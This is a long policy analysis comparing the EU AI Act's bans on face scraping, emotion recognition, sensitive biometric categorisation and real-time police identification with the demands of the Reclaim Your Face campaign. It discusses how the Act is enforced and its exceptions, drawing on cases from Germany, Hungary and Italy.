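# What the EU AI Act adopted on biometrics, measured against the demands of Reclaim Your Face

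## What Reclaim Your Face asked for and how the AI Act was made

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a short list of practices, attaches conditions to a longer list, and places few requirements on most other AI systems. Four of the eight bans in the 2024 text concern biometrics, the automated processing of people's faces, voices, gait and other features of body or behaviour.

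Reclaim Your Face is a coalition of civil society groups led by European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations. Since November 2020, the coalition has campaigned for the EU to ban what it calls biometric mass surveillance. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the coalition spent the next three years trying to change the draft. Some of its demands are now law, in whole or in part. A demand counts as met if the wording of the law meets it, whether or not the campaign brought about the change.

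### The terms

EDRi's *New ECI calls Europeans to stand together* (2021) uses "biometric mass surveillance" to mean the blanket capture of everyone's biometric data in places such as parks, train stations and shops. The Act does not use the phrase. Its bans depend on narrower terms defined in Article 3 of the adopted text, published by the Council of the European Union.

In biometric identification, software compares a person's features with a database of many people to find out who the person is. Biometric verification is a one-to-one check that people are who they say they are, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. Identification is remote when the person takes no active part, typically because a camera picks up the face from a distance. Such a system has to scan everyone who walks past, even when the police want a single suspect on a watchlist, which is why the coalition calls it mass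 surveillance.

The Act divides remote biometric identification by timing. Identification is real-time if the capture, comparison and result all happen without significant delay. Short delays still count as real time, so that nobody can avoid the rules by adding one, but the definition does not say how long a short delay can be. Anything slower is post-remote identification, such as a search through last week's CCTV footage.

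Biometric categorisation means assigning people to groups based on their biometric data, unless this is a technically necessary side feature of another commercial service. Emotion recognition means inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. A publicly accessible space is any publicly or privately owned physical place that an undetermined number of people can enter, such as a supermarket or a stadium, even if they need a ticket. Websites are excluded because they are not physical places.

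### The Initiative

The coalition first used a European Citizens' Initiative, the EU's official form of petition. If an initiative gets one million signatures, with a minimum number in each of at least seven member states, the Commission must respond, but it does not have to agree.

According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 7.1.2021* (2021), the organisers applied in October 2020 but had to rewrite their request because an Initiative can only request proposals for legal acts. They had also asked the Commission to issue a recommendation, open infringement procedures and carry out research. The Commission registered the amended version on 7 January 2021. As Wahl (2021) noted in *Commission Admits Initiative against Biometric Mass Surveillance*, registration meant only that the Initiative was legally admissible, and the Commission had not yet looked at the substance.

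Signature collection opened on 17 February 2021 and, after an extension for the pandemic, closed on 1 August 2022. Reclaim Your Face's *How do we make a change?* gives the final count as 78,092, under eight per cent of the million the coalition needed. The coalition's *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022) reports that only six of some 90 Initiatives had ever reached a million, all six with targeted advertising on social media, which a privacy campaign would not buy. Because the Initiative fell short, the Commission never had to respond to it. Any influence the coalition had on the Act came through lobbying, publicity and its members' contacts in the European Parliament.

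### Ten demands

The coalition set out ten demands across two texts. One is the Initiative with its annex, reproduced in Reclaim Your Face's *Why a European Citizens' Initiative?*. The other is an open letter of 10 May 2022 from 53 organisations to members of the European Parliament, published by ARTICLE 19 (2022), a free-expression group that signed it. By then the Commission had drafted the AI Act, and the letter proposed specific amendments to the draft.

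1. The ban on remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces should bind private companies as well as public authorities. Both texts contain this demand.
2. The ban should cover recorded material as well as live identification. The letter spells this out; the Initiative draws no line between the two.
3. The ban should have no exceptions. The letter asked Parliament to delete those in the Commission's draft.
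4. The ban should extend to public spaces "including online", a phrase from the Initiative's annex.
5. Nobody should develop such systems or deploy them "even on a trial basis". This comes from the Initiative.
6. The law should stop harmful biometric categorisation. The Initiative asked for a ban on biometric profiling in publicly accessible spaces, the letter for an end to "discriminatory or manipulative" categorisation.
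7. The law should deal with emotion recognition. The letter asked lawmakers to "properly address the risks", and the coalition later asked for more.
8. Member states should disclose any use of the technology to their data protection authority, which would assess in advance whether it is lawful and proportionate. This and the next two demands come from the annex.
9. The Commission should issue guidance that prevents "national discretion" over uses that unduly restrict fundamental rights.
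10. The Commission should stop funding research and development of biometric mass surveillance technologies, including tools to predict behaviour or emotions.

The first three demands describe the scope of one central ban, which the coalition worded more strictly over time. The main text of the Initiative opposes "indiscriminate or arbitrarily-targeted uses", and only insofar as they can interfere with rights unnecessarily or disproportionately. A government could reply that a court-approved search for one named murderer is neither indiscriminate nor arbitrary. The annex weakens that reply by treating biometric identification in public spaces as inherently disproportionate, and the letter rules the reply out entirely. The letter would still allow phone unlocking and passport gates.

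The signatories opposed exceptions. They argued that data protection law should already rule out most of these uses, so a narrow ban with a list of exceptions would in practice give the police a legal basis they had lacked. The strength of this argument depends on how one reads the older law. The annex itself acknowledges that the principles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and of the Law Enforcement Directive, its counterpart for the police, are "subject to broad exceptions", and that the directive leaves member states discretion to permit such uses. If so, the exceptions in the AI Act would mostly confirm a gap that already existed.

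On emotion recognition, the letter asked for less than a ban, since lawmakers could "properly address" a risk with a labelling duty or an impact assessment. It was arguably also milder than the Initiative, whose annex said that claims to predict emotions have no reliable scientific foundation and whose ban on profiling in public spaces could have covered many such systems. By June 2023 the coalition wanted more. EDRi said in a statement carried by EUbusiness' *EU Parliament calls for ban of public facial recognition* (2023) that the coalition would keep fighting for full protection from "all emotion recognition", along with all retrospective identification and automated behavioural detection in public spaces. The sentence leaves open whether "in public spaces" applies to all three or only the last. Two EDRi staff members repeated the point five days later in Social Europe's *European Parliament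 on AI Act* (2023). Demand 7 therefore has an earlier and a later version, and the Act could satisfy one without the other.

A law on AI products could not meet every demand on the list. The Act governs the sale and use of AI systems, while the EU funds research through separate programmes with their own rules, so demand 10 needed a different decision from a different part of the Commission. The annex had proposed four accompanying measures, which correspond to demands 8, 9 and 10 and a further request to base funding rules on the EU's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. In its registration decision, the European Commission registered none of them because none asked for a legal act. It added that a future proposal could take some of them into account, and named guidance to member states, the role of data protection authorities and the ethics guidelines, but not the end to research funding.

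The Act's scope covers only part of demand 5. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, so a laboratory can develop a system that the police may not use. This exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, such as a trial on a street. The same article excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which limits how far the Act can meet any of the demands.

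### From the Commission's draft to the final text

The Commission's draft of April 2021 banned only one biometric practice, real-time identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. It made exceptions for three purposes: to search for specific victims of crime, including missing children; to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; and to find or prosecute suspects of listed offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years. The ban did not cover private companies or police identifying people in recordings.

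In June 2021 the EU's two data protection bodies, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, called for a ban. In October Parliament backed one in a non-binding resolution on AI in criminal law. In May 2022, the month of the open letter, the two members leading Parliament's work on the Act also supported a ban. Reclaim Your Face counts their support among its results, though they may have needed little persuading after the October vote.

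The Council, which represents the national governments, settled its position on 6 December 2022. Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. According to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*, the plenary rejected amendments from the centre-right European People's Party that would have softened the text on remote biometric identification. Parliament's negotiating text came closer to the coalition's demands than any other EU institution's. The table draws on the amendments in the European Parliament's *Texts adopted* (2023) and on its summary of the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

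| Practice | Commission draft, April 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time identification in publicly accessible spaces | Ban for law enforcement, with three exceptions | Ban for everyone, no exceptions |
| Post-remote identification | No ban | Ban, except for prosecuting serious crimes with a judge's authorisation |
| Biometric categorisation | No ban | Ban where it uses or infers sensitive or protected attributes such as gender, ethnic origin, religion or citizenship status; exception for approved therapy with consent |
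| Emotion recognition | No ban | Ban in law enforcement, border management, workplaces and education |
| Untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV to build databases | No ban | Ban |

Parliament changed the ban on live identification mostly by deleting text. It removed the words that limited the ban to law enforcement, along with all three exceptions, which is what the letter had asked for on live identification. It also widened the definitions. The Commission's draft counted data as biometric only if they allowed or confirmed someone's unique identification, and the data used by a system that reads moods from faces might not meet that test. Parliament added a category of "biometric-based data" without the test. The final Act achieved a similar result more simply, by dropping the test from the definition of biometric data.

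Even this position left some demands unmet. Police could still have searched recorded footage in serious cases, and shops could still have used emotion recognition on their customers. Parliament also kept the definition of a publicly accessible space as a physical place. It addressed the demand about online spaces mainly by banning the building of databases of scraped faces, which is narrower than a ban on identifying people online. EDRi welcomed the vote as "in many ways a win" and criticised it chiefly for offering migrants too little protection.

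Negotiations with the Council began that same evening and ended in a deal on 9 December 2023. Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU* described it as a departure from the full ban that Parliament had supported. The deal restored police exceptions for live identification, and the rule on recorded footage was loosened afterwards, while officials were finishing the text. According to European Sources Online, Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024, the Council followed on 21 May, and the Act was published on 12 July. It entered into force on 1 August 2024.

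### Prohibited and high-risk

Most of the practices the coalition objected to ended up in one of two tiers of the Act. One tier is the prohibited practices in Article 5. The bans on face scraping, emotion recognition and sensitive categorisation cover both selling a system for the prohibited purpose and using it. The ban on live identification covers only use, so a company may still sell the equipment.

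The Act allows high-risk systems under certain conditions. The provider, meaning whoever develops the system or markets it under its own name, must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets requirements for documentation, human oversight and other matters. The deployer, meaning the body that uses the system, also has duties. Annex III of the Act lists the uses that count as high-risk. A provider can argue that a listed system is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk, unless the system profiles people.

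The choice between these tiers was in dispute before the Act was drafted. The Commission's White Paper on AI of February 2020 planned to treat remote biometric identification as high-risk. The Initiative's annex replied that a proper study of the technology's effects on fundamental rights could only have found it disproportionate, and that no conformity assessment would fix that.

A company that breaks a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *EU AI Act prohibited practices* lists these figures alongside the lower tiers of fines. Police forces may not face these penalties, because Article 99 of the Act lets each member state decide how far such fines apply to its public authorities.

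The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the Commission published guidelines on interpreting them two days later. The guidelines are not binding, as *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes, and the Court of Justice of the EU has the final say. Authorities have been able to enforce the bans since 2 August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, written about a year after the bans took effect, found that none had yet announced any action under them. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. Its recitals, in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attribute the postponement to delays in technical standards and in setting up national oversight.

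## The bans on face scraping, emotion recognition and sensitive categorisation

Three of the Act's four biometric bans apply to companies as well as public authorities. Article 5(1)(e) bans scraping faces to build recognition databases, Article 5(1)(f) bans emotion recognition at work and in education, and Article 5(1)(g) bans sorting people by certain sensitive traits.

Each ban has several conditions and covers only systems that meet all of them. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) is the main guide to these conditions, with examples of systems that fall inside and outside the bans. A system outside the bans may still break other laws, especially the GDPR.

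### Face scraping

Scraping means collecting material automatically, for example with a program that crawls through websites. The ban applies if four conditions hold:

1. Someone sells, puts into service or uses an AI system.
2. The system creates or expands a facial recognition database.
3. It does so through untargeted scraping.
4. The images come from the internet or from CCTV footage.

The European Commission interprets "database" broadly, to include temporary or decentralised collections and those built mainly for another purpose, as long as they can be used to match faces. Scraping is untargeted if it collects as many faces as possible without looking for a particular person or group. A police force may therefore use a crawler to look for one specific criminal, or for pictures of victims that human traffickers post on social media. It may not build a general database by scraping one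 group at a time, because the Commission looks at the end result.

In the guidelines' example of a banned system, an unnamed company scrapes faces from sites such as Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, converts each face into a mathematical representation, and lets users upload a photo to look for a match. The description closely fits Clearview AI, an American company that sells face searches to police forces. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024) gives Clearview as the typical case.

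European data protection authorities fined Clearview under the GDPR before the ban. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Italian and French authorities each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30 million in September 2024. All three found that Clearview had no lawful basis for processing people's data and had not respected their rights to see and erase it. The Italian authority also ordered the company to delete its data on people in Italy.

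Even if scraping faces was already illegal, the new ban tightens the law, most clearly for the police. The Law Enforcement Directive allows them to process biometric data where this is strictly necessary and national law authorises it, so a government could try to justify a scraped database. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks such an attempt would probably fail, but the AI Act rules out any such justification. The scraping ban is the only one of the four biometric bans with no exceptions.

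The ban on face scraping does not cover targeted scraping, scraping without AI, or the collection of other biometric data, such as voice samples. It also leaves out collections of faces that serve only to train or test AI models and do not identify anyone. EDRi's guide therefore overstates the ban when it describes it as covering "all scraping of the internet to get facial images" for biometric databases.

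Existing databases are a more serious gap. The European Commission says that a database built before the ban applied, and not expanded since by AI scraping, only has to comply with data protection law. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that police might be able to keep using such databases, and leaves open whether they may use one built outside the EU. Data protection law should close much of this gap, since the Commission says that neither the GDPR nor the Law Enforcement Directive offers a legal basis for collecting or using faces in this way. But these older laws did not stop Clearview from building its database.

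Enforcement has been weak so far. PimEyes is a search engine that takes a photo of a face and returns similar faces from across the web, with links to where they appeared. In *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt*, Köver (2026) reported in October 2026 that it was still offering German users a subscription for €32.90 a month, with up to 75 searches a day. PimEyes compares each photo with measurements of billions of faces found online, so Köver considers it very likely that the service relies on the banned technology. PimEyes could argue that its database predates the ban, but that argument would only work if it had stopped adding faces.

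Germany did not appoint the Bundesnetzagentur as its supervisory authority until the summer of 2026. By October the agency had received one complaint about PimEyes, and it declined to comment on current or planned proceedings. It can open an investigation without a complaint.

#### The German plans for police face searches

Through a set of bills, the German government wants to let the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) and the Federal Police search the internet for a person's face, and to let the migration office identify asylum seekers by facial recognition. Whether this is compatible with the Act's ban on face scraping depends partly on whether it is technically possible to search the internet for a face without first building a database.

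AlgorithmWatch's *Durchsuchen von Internetbildern zur Gesichtserkennung* (2025), a technical report commissioned by the Berlin-based NGO, addresses this question. Its answer is no in practice, according to the summary in *Biometrischer Abgleich mit Bildern aus dem Internet* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service. A program could in theory crawl the web afresh for each search, compare every face it found and delete the pictures afterwards, but results would take months or years. Limiting the search to a few large platforms would still leave billions of images. Ordinary image search engines do not help either, because they match pictures by text or general appearance, which is a poor way to pick out one person's face.

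The research service consulted three more experts, who agreed on the main points. They noted that a neural network's weights might function as a database without being one in the usual sense, but they considered this and other workarounds largely theoretical.

A government could use the European Commission's guidelines to defend a live search, in which a system receives a picture of a person and searches the internet for matches. The Commission counts this as targeted scraping and doubts that the matches form a "database". But if the experts are right, a live search of the whole internet is impracticable, so a service that returns results in seconds must depend on an index of faces scraped in advance, and the Act bans building such an index.

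The BKA's solution is to use someone else's index. At a parliamentary hearing on 21 September 2026, its vice-president, Martina Link, welcomed the fact that the bills would let the police use outside providers such as PimEyes. Köver (2026) reported in *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig* that Link said this would spare the authorities from collecting and storing the images themselves, which the AI Act forbids. Köver objected that the providers' own collections also break the Act.

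It is less clear whether the police would break the ban themselves. The ban covers using a system that creates or expands a database, and the Commission treats later identifying someone as a matter for other rules. Police who only send queries to PimEyes could argue that they are identifying someone, not using a system to create or expand a database. This seems to me too close to what the ban was meant to prevent, but the wording does not settle the question.

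Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), of AlgorithmWatch's own staff, had no such doubts. They called the planned powers contrary to EU law and asked the government to withdraw the bills. Vogtschmidt, Bünger and colleagues (2026), of the left-wing party Die Linke, were more pessimistic about the Act. In *Für öffentliche Räume ohne automatisierte biometrische Erkennungssysteme*, they read the research service's paper as confirming several ways around the ban: a targeted investigation, a database built without AI, the use of voices or movement instead of faces, and the Act's exclusion of national security. They asked for a national ban in addition to the EU's.

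Demand 4, that the ban on biometric identification should extend to public spaces "including online", is therefore partly met. The Act bans building the databases but not identifying people online. This difference may matter less in practice, since the technical evidence suggests that large-scale face search cannot work without such a database. Strict enforcement could therefore stop most such searches. The demand would remain unmet for searches by voice, for instance, and for databases that already exist.

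### Emotion recognition

The ban on emotion recognition also has four conditions. Someone must sell, put into service or use an AI system; the system must infer people's emotions; this must happen at work or in education; and the purpose must not be medical or related to safety. The ban's wording does not mention biometric data, but the European Commission interprets it as covering only systems that use such data, because the Act defines emotion recognition that way. The ban can therefore cover a program that infers someone's mood from their face, voice or way of typing, but not one that infers it from the text of an email.

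A call centre may not use voice recognition to track whether its staff are angry, but it may use it to track whether customers are angry, for example to help staff deal with them. The Commission would also allow emotion recognition on staff for training, if the results do not reach human resources and cannot affect anyone's promotion or assessment.

The Commission reads "workplace" to cover job applicants, volunteers and people who work from a car or at home. Education includes vocational schools and entrance tests. A school may not use AI to measure pupils' interest in a lesson, but it may track their eye movements during an online exam to detect cheating, as long as the software does not also infer that they are anxious.

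The definition of an emotion is open to some dispute. A system that detects a smile is performing emotion recognition only if it infers an emotion from it, such as happiness. Pain and fatigue count as physical states, not emotions, so a system that warns a tired lorry driver is outside the ban and needs no exception.

The Commission interprets the exceptions narrowly. Safety means protecting life and health, so an employer cannot rely on it to prevent theft or fraud. The medical exception could cover a tool that helps an autistic employee understand colleagues' emotions, but not one that monitors staff for burnout or depression. An employer may measure stress where a loss of concentration would be dangerous, such as around hazardous chemicals, but may not then use the data to judge performance.

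#### Why the ban stops there

The coalition's main objection to emotion recognition was that it does not work, and EDRi later described such systems as pseudoscientific mind-reading. EU lawmakers accepted much of this. In recital 44, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, they expressed "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of the technology, noting that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that even one person's expressions vary. They listed limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability as key shortcomings.

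All of these problems also arise outside workplaces and schools, so they do not explain why the ban applies only there. Lawmakers based that limit on a second argument, the imbalance of power between employers and workers and between schools and students. Someone who may lose a job or fail a course cannot easily refuse emotion recognition. The European Commission adds that the technology can be beneficial in medicine and safety, which accounts for the exceptions.

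I do not find in this reasoning a good case for leaving out the police.

A person in a police interview or at a border post has less power than most employees and often cannot leave. Parliament's 2023 text also banned emotion recognition in those settings, but that part of the ban was dropped during negotiations with the Council. Recital 44 gives no reason for treating these settings differently.

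Outside work and education, the Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk, so police and border authorities may use it under conditions that the Digital Omnibus has postponed. Deployers must tell people when they are exposed to it, but EDRi points out that this duty does not apply to law enforcement. Under recital 63, the high-risk label does not by itself make a use lawful, so the police still need a legal basis in other law.

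The guidelines also give shops and event organisers a good deal of freedom. A supermarket may use cameras to detect a customer who seems about to commit a robbery, provided it has safeguards and does not track its staff. Stadium security may scan a crowd for angry faces. Both uses are close to what the coalition meant by surveillance of public spaces.

Whether the AI Act meets demand 7 depends on the version of the demand. The Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education and sets conditions on it elsewhere, which arguably meets the milder 2022 request, at least on paper. It meets the later demand for protection from all emotion recognition only in those two settings.

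### Biometric categorisation

Article 5(1)(g) has five conditions. Someone must sell, put into service or use a system; it must be a biometric categorisation system; it must categorise people individually; it must do so on the basis of their biometric data; and the aim must be to deduce or infer one of the following traits:

- sexual orientation or sex life
- race
- religion or philosophical convictions
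- membership of a trade union
- political views

The ban covers only systems that infer the listed traits. The Act classes categorisation by other sensitive or protected traits as high-risk. EDRi criticises the omission of gender, gender identity, health and disability from the list. Parliament's 2023 text had included gender.

The European Commission gives, as one example of a banned system, one that analyses photos people upload to a social media platform, infers their political orientation and sends them targeted political messages. A filter that analyses a shopper's face to let them preview a product on themselves is allowed, because it is a technical side feature of selling the product. The ban also applies when a provider claims that its system can infer a trait, such as a person's religion from their face, even if the system does not work.

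A joint civil society statement of April 2024 describes the ban on sensitive categorisation as limited to workplaces and education. In the Act, that limit applies to the ban on emotion recognition. The categorisation ban has no such limit and applies in shops, on streets and online.

#### Can the police sort people by skin colour?

The ban on sensitive categorisation does not cover "labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets", or "categorising of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". There are sensible reasons for the first exception. Developers may need to label faces by ethnic group to check that a dataset represents everyone fairly, and doctors may need to sort images by skin colour to diagnose cancer. The European Commission's example for law enforcement is police filtering suspected child abuse images by age, gender, eye colour or scars to identify victims.

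The coalition claims that this carve-out lets police sort people in CCTV footage by skin colour. On the Commission's reading, that is correct, though police may not need the carve-out. Its guidelines say the ban covers a system that deduces someone's race from their voice, but not one that categorises people by skin or eye colour. This distinction applies to any user, so a shop could rely on it too.

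The distinction between filtering by skin colour and inferring race is thin. Police who filter footage for dark-skinned men will find mostly the same people as police who filter it for Black men, and a court might decide that the first search also infers race. The carve-out would then matter, because its last words, read literally, could let the police categorise anyone by any trait, including race. Recital 30 supports a narrower reading, in which the police may only sort datasets they acquired lawfully, and gives hair and eye colour as examples. Even that reading would probably cover CCTV recordings the police obtained legally.

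The Law Enforcement Directive still prohibits profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data such as ethnic origin. It does not prohibit every search by physical appearance, and police routinely work from witness descriptions that mention skin colour. The risk of discrimination is greater if police search by skin colour without a description of a particular suspect, and the AI Act does little to distinguish the two cases.

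The Act partly meets demand 6. The Initiative wanted a ban on biometric profiling in publicly accessible spaces. The Act's ban is broader in that it applies everywhere, but it covers fewer traits and leaves some uses open to the police. The letter's request to end "discriminatory" categorisation presumably included categorisation by gender or disability, which the Act regulates but does not ban.

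### Exports

All three bans stop a company from selling a prohibited system in the EU. Civil society groups have criticised the Act for still allowing European companies to sell such systems abroad. In the Act, "placing on the market" means the EU market, so a company in France could develop software that infers ethnicity from faces and sell it only to a foreign police force.

The gap is smaller for scraping. A company that runs its scraper in the EU is using a banned system, wherever its customers are. It could still sell the scraping software itself to a buyer outside the EU. None of the coalition's ten demands mentions exports, but demand 5 was that nobody develop biometric mass surveillance systems. Meeting it would have prevented many of these sales.

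## Live identification by police: the ban and its exceptions

The fourth biometric ban, in Article 5(1)(h), concerns police cameras that identify people as they walk past, the practice the coalition is best known for opposing. It is the only one of the four bans that lets member states allow the banned practice.

Lawmakers explained the ban in the recitals, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces. They said live identification can make people feel constantly watched and discourage them from protesting. Its errors can discriminate by age, ethnicity, race, sex or disability, and officers have little time to check a result before acting on it.

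### What the ban covers

The ban covers only the use of a system, and only when that use is in real time, in a publicly accessible space and for law enforcement. If any of these conditions is not met, the system will usually still count as high-risk.

The Act sets no time limit after which identification stops counting as real-time. The Commission's guidelines, quoted in EDRi's *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary*, treat a delay as significant at least once the person has probably left the place where the camera recorded them. This suggests that police who identify marchers during the march are doing so in real time, even if an officer uploads each picture by hand.

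The ban does not cover borders and migration detention centres because they do not count as publicly accessible spaces. EDRi strongly opposes this exclusion. Officers in any location may still run a face search on someone in front of them who refuses or is unable to give a name.

Law enforcement includes work that others do on behalf of the police. Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law whom EDRi cites, thinks the term could cover banks checking for money laundering. The term does not cover a shop looking for thieves on its own behalf. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that, under the guidelines, the ban does not apply to searches for missing people in countries that treat them as an administrative matter. The GDPR applies to those searches instead.

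Denmark and Ireland have opt-outs from EU policy on policing and criminal justice. The ban does not bind Denmark, and it binds Ireland only where Ireland takes part in the related EU rules on police and judicial cooperation.

### The three exceptions

A member state may allow live identification where it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes. The Commission's draft listed the same three purposes, with different limits.

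| Purpose | Commission draft, 2021 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding victims and missing people | Specific potential victims of any crime, including missing children | Specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation; missing persons of any age |
| Preventing harm | A specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack | The same kind of threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack, whether present or foreseeable |
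| Locating or identifying suspects | 32 listed offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years | 16 listed offences with a maximum sentence of at least four years |

In the draft, the third exception covered 32 offences taken from the European arrest warrant. Lawmakers cut the list to 16 because live identification would be more useful and more proportionate for some crimes than for others. The remaining offences, listed in Annex II, are terrorism, human trafficking, sexual exploitation of children, drug trafficking, arms trafficking, murder and grievous bodily injury, the organ trade, trafficking in nuclear material, kidnapping and hostage-taking, crimes within the jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court, hijacking of aircraft or ships, rape, environmental crime, organised or armed robbery, sabotage, and participation in a criminal organisation involved in any of the others.

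The four-year threshold refers to the longest sentence the law allows, not the one a suspect is likely to get, so small-time drug dealing could meet it. National law defines the offences and sets the sentences, so police may be able to search for a suspect in one country but not in another.

The other two exceptions became narrower in some ways and broader in others. The first now covers victims of only a few crimes but also covers missing adults. The second now includes "foreseeable" terrorist threats, which EDRi thinks allows speculative use. A recital adds that serious disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power network, can count as an imminent threat to life.

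### An armed robbery suspect, step by step

Suppose police have a photograph of a man suspected of armed robbery, and an informant tells them he will travel through the central station on Friday afternoon. They want to compare the face of everyone in the station with the photograph.

The police cannot use the exceptions until their member state adopts a law allowing it. Under Article 5(5), the law must specify which of the three purposes and which of the offences it covers, and how the police request authorisation. The government must notify the Commission of these rules within 30 days of adopting them. If the law leaves out robbery, the police cannot use live identification to find a robbery suspect.

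Next, under Article 5(2), the police must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment. It describes how, when and how often they will use the system, whom it will affect, what harm it could do, and how people will oversee it. They must also register the system in an EU database, though in an urgent case they may do so later. EDRi's guide says that urgency also waives the impact assessment, but the article doesn't allow this.

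The police then need authorisation under Article 5(3) from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decisions are binding. They must present objective evidence or clear indications that the search is necessary and proportionate. The court or authority weighs the harm that could follow if the police did not use the system against the consequences for the rights of everyone affected. It must also limit the search to the period, area and people strictly necessary, which here might mean searching for one person at one station for one afternoon.

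If the informant calls only ten minutes before the man arrives, the police may start without authorisation, but they must request it within 24 hours. If the court refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and the results. They may keep material they obtained lawfully under other rules, which could include the station's ordinary CCTV recordings.

If the system finds a match, the police may not arrest the man on that basis alone. Two trained people must each confirm the match first. The police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are targeting, not to find out who else is in the station.

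EDRi reads "confirm" to mean that the police must already know who the suspect is. This is hard to reconcile with the third exception, which expressly allows the "identification" of suspects. A more natural reading is that the police must be looking for a particular person but don't necessarily need a name.

Article 5(4) requires the police to notify the data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, the body that enforces the Act, without including sensitive operational data. Articles 5(6) and 5(7) require those authorities to report to the Commission each year and the Commission to publish a report based on aggregated national data. The public may therefore learn how many searches the courts approved, but not necessarily that one took place at this station.

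For live identification by police, the Act partly meets demand 8, on the role of data protection authorities. These authorities learn of each use, but a court or another independent body carries out the advance check.

No court could authorise a live identification search for a shoplifter, however often the person had stolen and whatever the maximum sentence, because theft is not in Annex II. If the shoplifter had threatened staff with a knife, the police might be able to treat the case as armed robbery, which is listed.

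### Do the exceptions legalise mass surveillance?

The limits on time, place and person restrict how often police can scan a crowd and whom they can look for. They do not address the coalition's main objection, which is that scanning a crowd treats everyone in it as a suspect.

EDRi also argues that the Act moves towards legalising a practice that no EU country had expressly allowed. Before member states gave the Act their final approval, Austria's government said in a statement that the exceptions were "too far-reaching" and out of line with the Austrian understanding of proportionate interference with fundamental rights.

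The case for the exceptions is that a few purposes matter enough to outweigh the risks, and that the conditions keep live identification rare. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the overlapping checks deliberately try to leave very little room for it. A police force must justify its use of the system in the impact assessment, and then each search to a court.

The coalition's claim about the law needs some qualification. According to a recital, the Act does not provide the legal basis for processing people's data, so a government still has to create one. The Act also overrides the more general wording of the Law Enforcement Directive, so a government can no longer use that wording to try to authorise live identification for burglary or fraud. But EDRi knew of no data protection authority that had approved live identification under the directive. If the courts would have rejected it too, the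 Act's exceptions gave governments a legal option they had lacked.

EDRi sees some benefit in the new rules. Without a national law, any use by the police is clearly illegal, and people can complain to the authorities. Member states may also be stricter than the Act by leaving out some exceptions, raising the sentence threshold, removing the allowance for urgent cases, or banning the practice completely. EDRi expected Germany and Austria to be the most open to a full ban.

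### Hungary's protest law

On 18 March 2025, the Hungarian parliament passed amendments that in effect banned LGBTQI+ demonstrations, including Budapest Pride. They passed within 24 hours and without public debate. Taking part in such a demonstration became an infraction, a minor offence punishable by a fine. The amendments, which took effect on 15 April 2025, also let the authorities use facial recognition to identify suspects in any infraction, including jaywalking. Previously, they could use it only if the offence carried a custodial sentence.

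EDRi explains that police can connect directly to a system at the Hungarian Institute for Forensic Sciences and submit a still image. The system compares the face with a register built from sources such as identity cards, passports and driving licences, and returns the five closest matches. The police then decide which one may be the suspect. The institute's standard procedure requires two experts to agree independently on a match.

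EDRi concludes that the law breaches Article 5(1)(h) and makes a strong case that the purpose is law enforcement. Hungary's own data law treats the processing of data on infractions as law enforcement, and the EU's Court of Justice looks at the nature of an offence and its penalty as well as its label. Both points weaken Hungary's possible reply that an infraction is not a criminal offence. Organising a banned demonstration is in any case a crime, with up to a year in prison. That maximum is far below the four-year threshold, and the offence is not in Annex II, so none of the exceptions could apply.

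The argument about timing is weaker. EDRi believes that officers could submit stills from their own video while a protest is under way, and it filed a freedom of information request to check this. If officers wait until the next day, they are searching recordings, which the Act does not ban. EDRi objects that the Hungarian law does not require them to wait. This is a good reason to distrust the law, but the Act bans using a real-time system, so proving a breach would require evidence of what the police do.

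Hungary did not rely on the exceptions, so deleting them would not have prevented this law. The case is a better test of the benefit EDRi saw in the Act, which was that it made unauthorised use clearly illegal. The ban gave campaigners a legal argument, but neither it nor the other bans led to any announced enforcement in their first year.

### Italy's decree

Italy used the exceptions in a government draft decree, *Atto del Governo n. 418* (2026), which reached the Chamber of Deputies on 24 June 2026. The interior minister, Matteo Piantedosi, promised that there would be no "Big Brother" and no mass record-keeping on citizens. Padella (2026), in *AI Act all'italiana*, objected that the draft allowed the authorities to collect the faces of everyone at public events, including political demonstrations.

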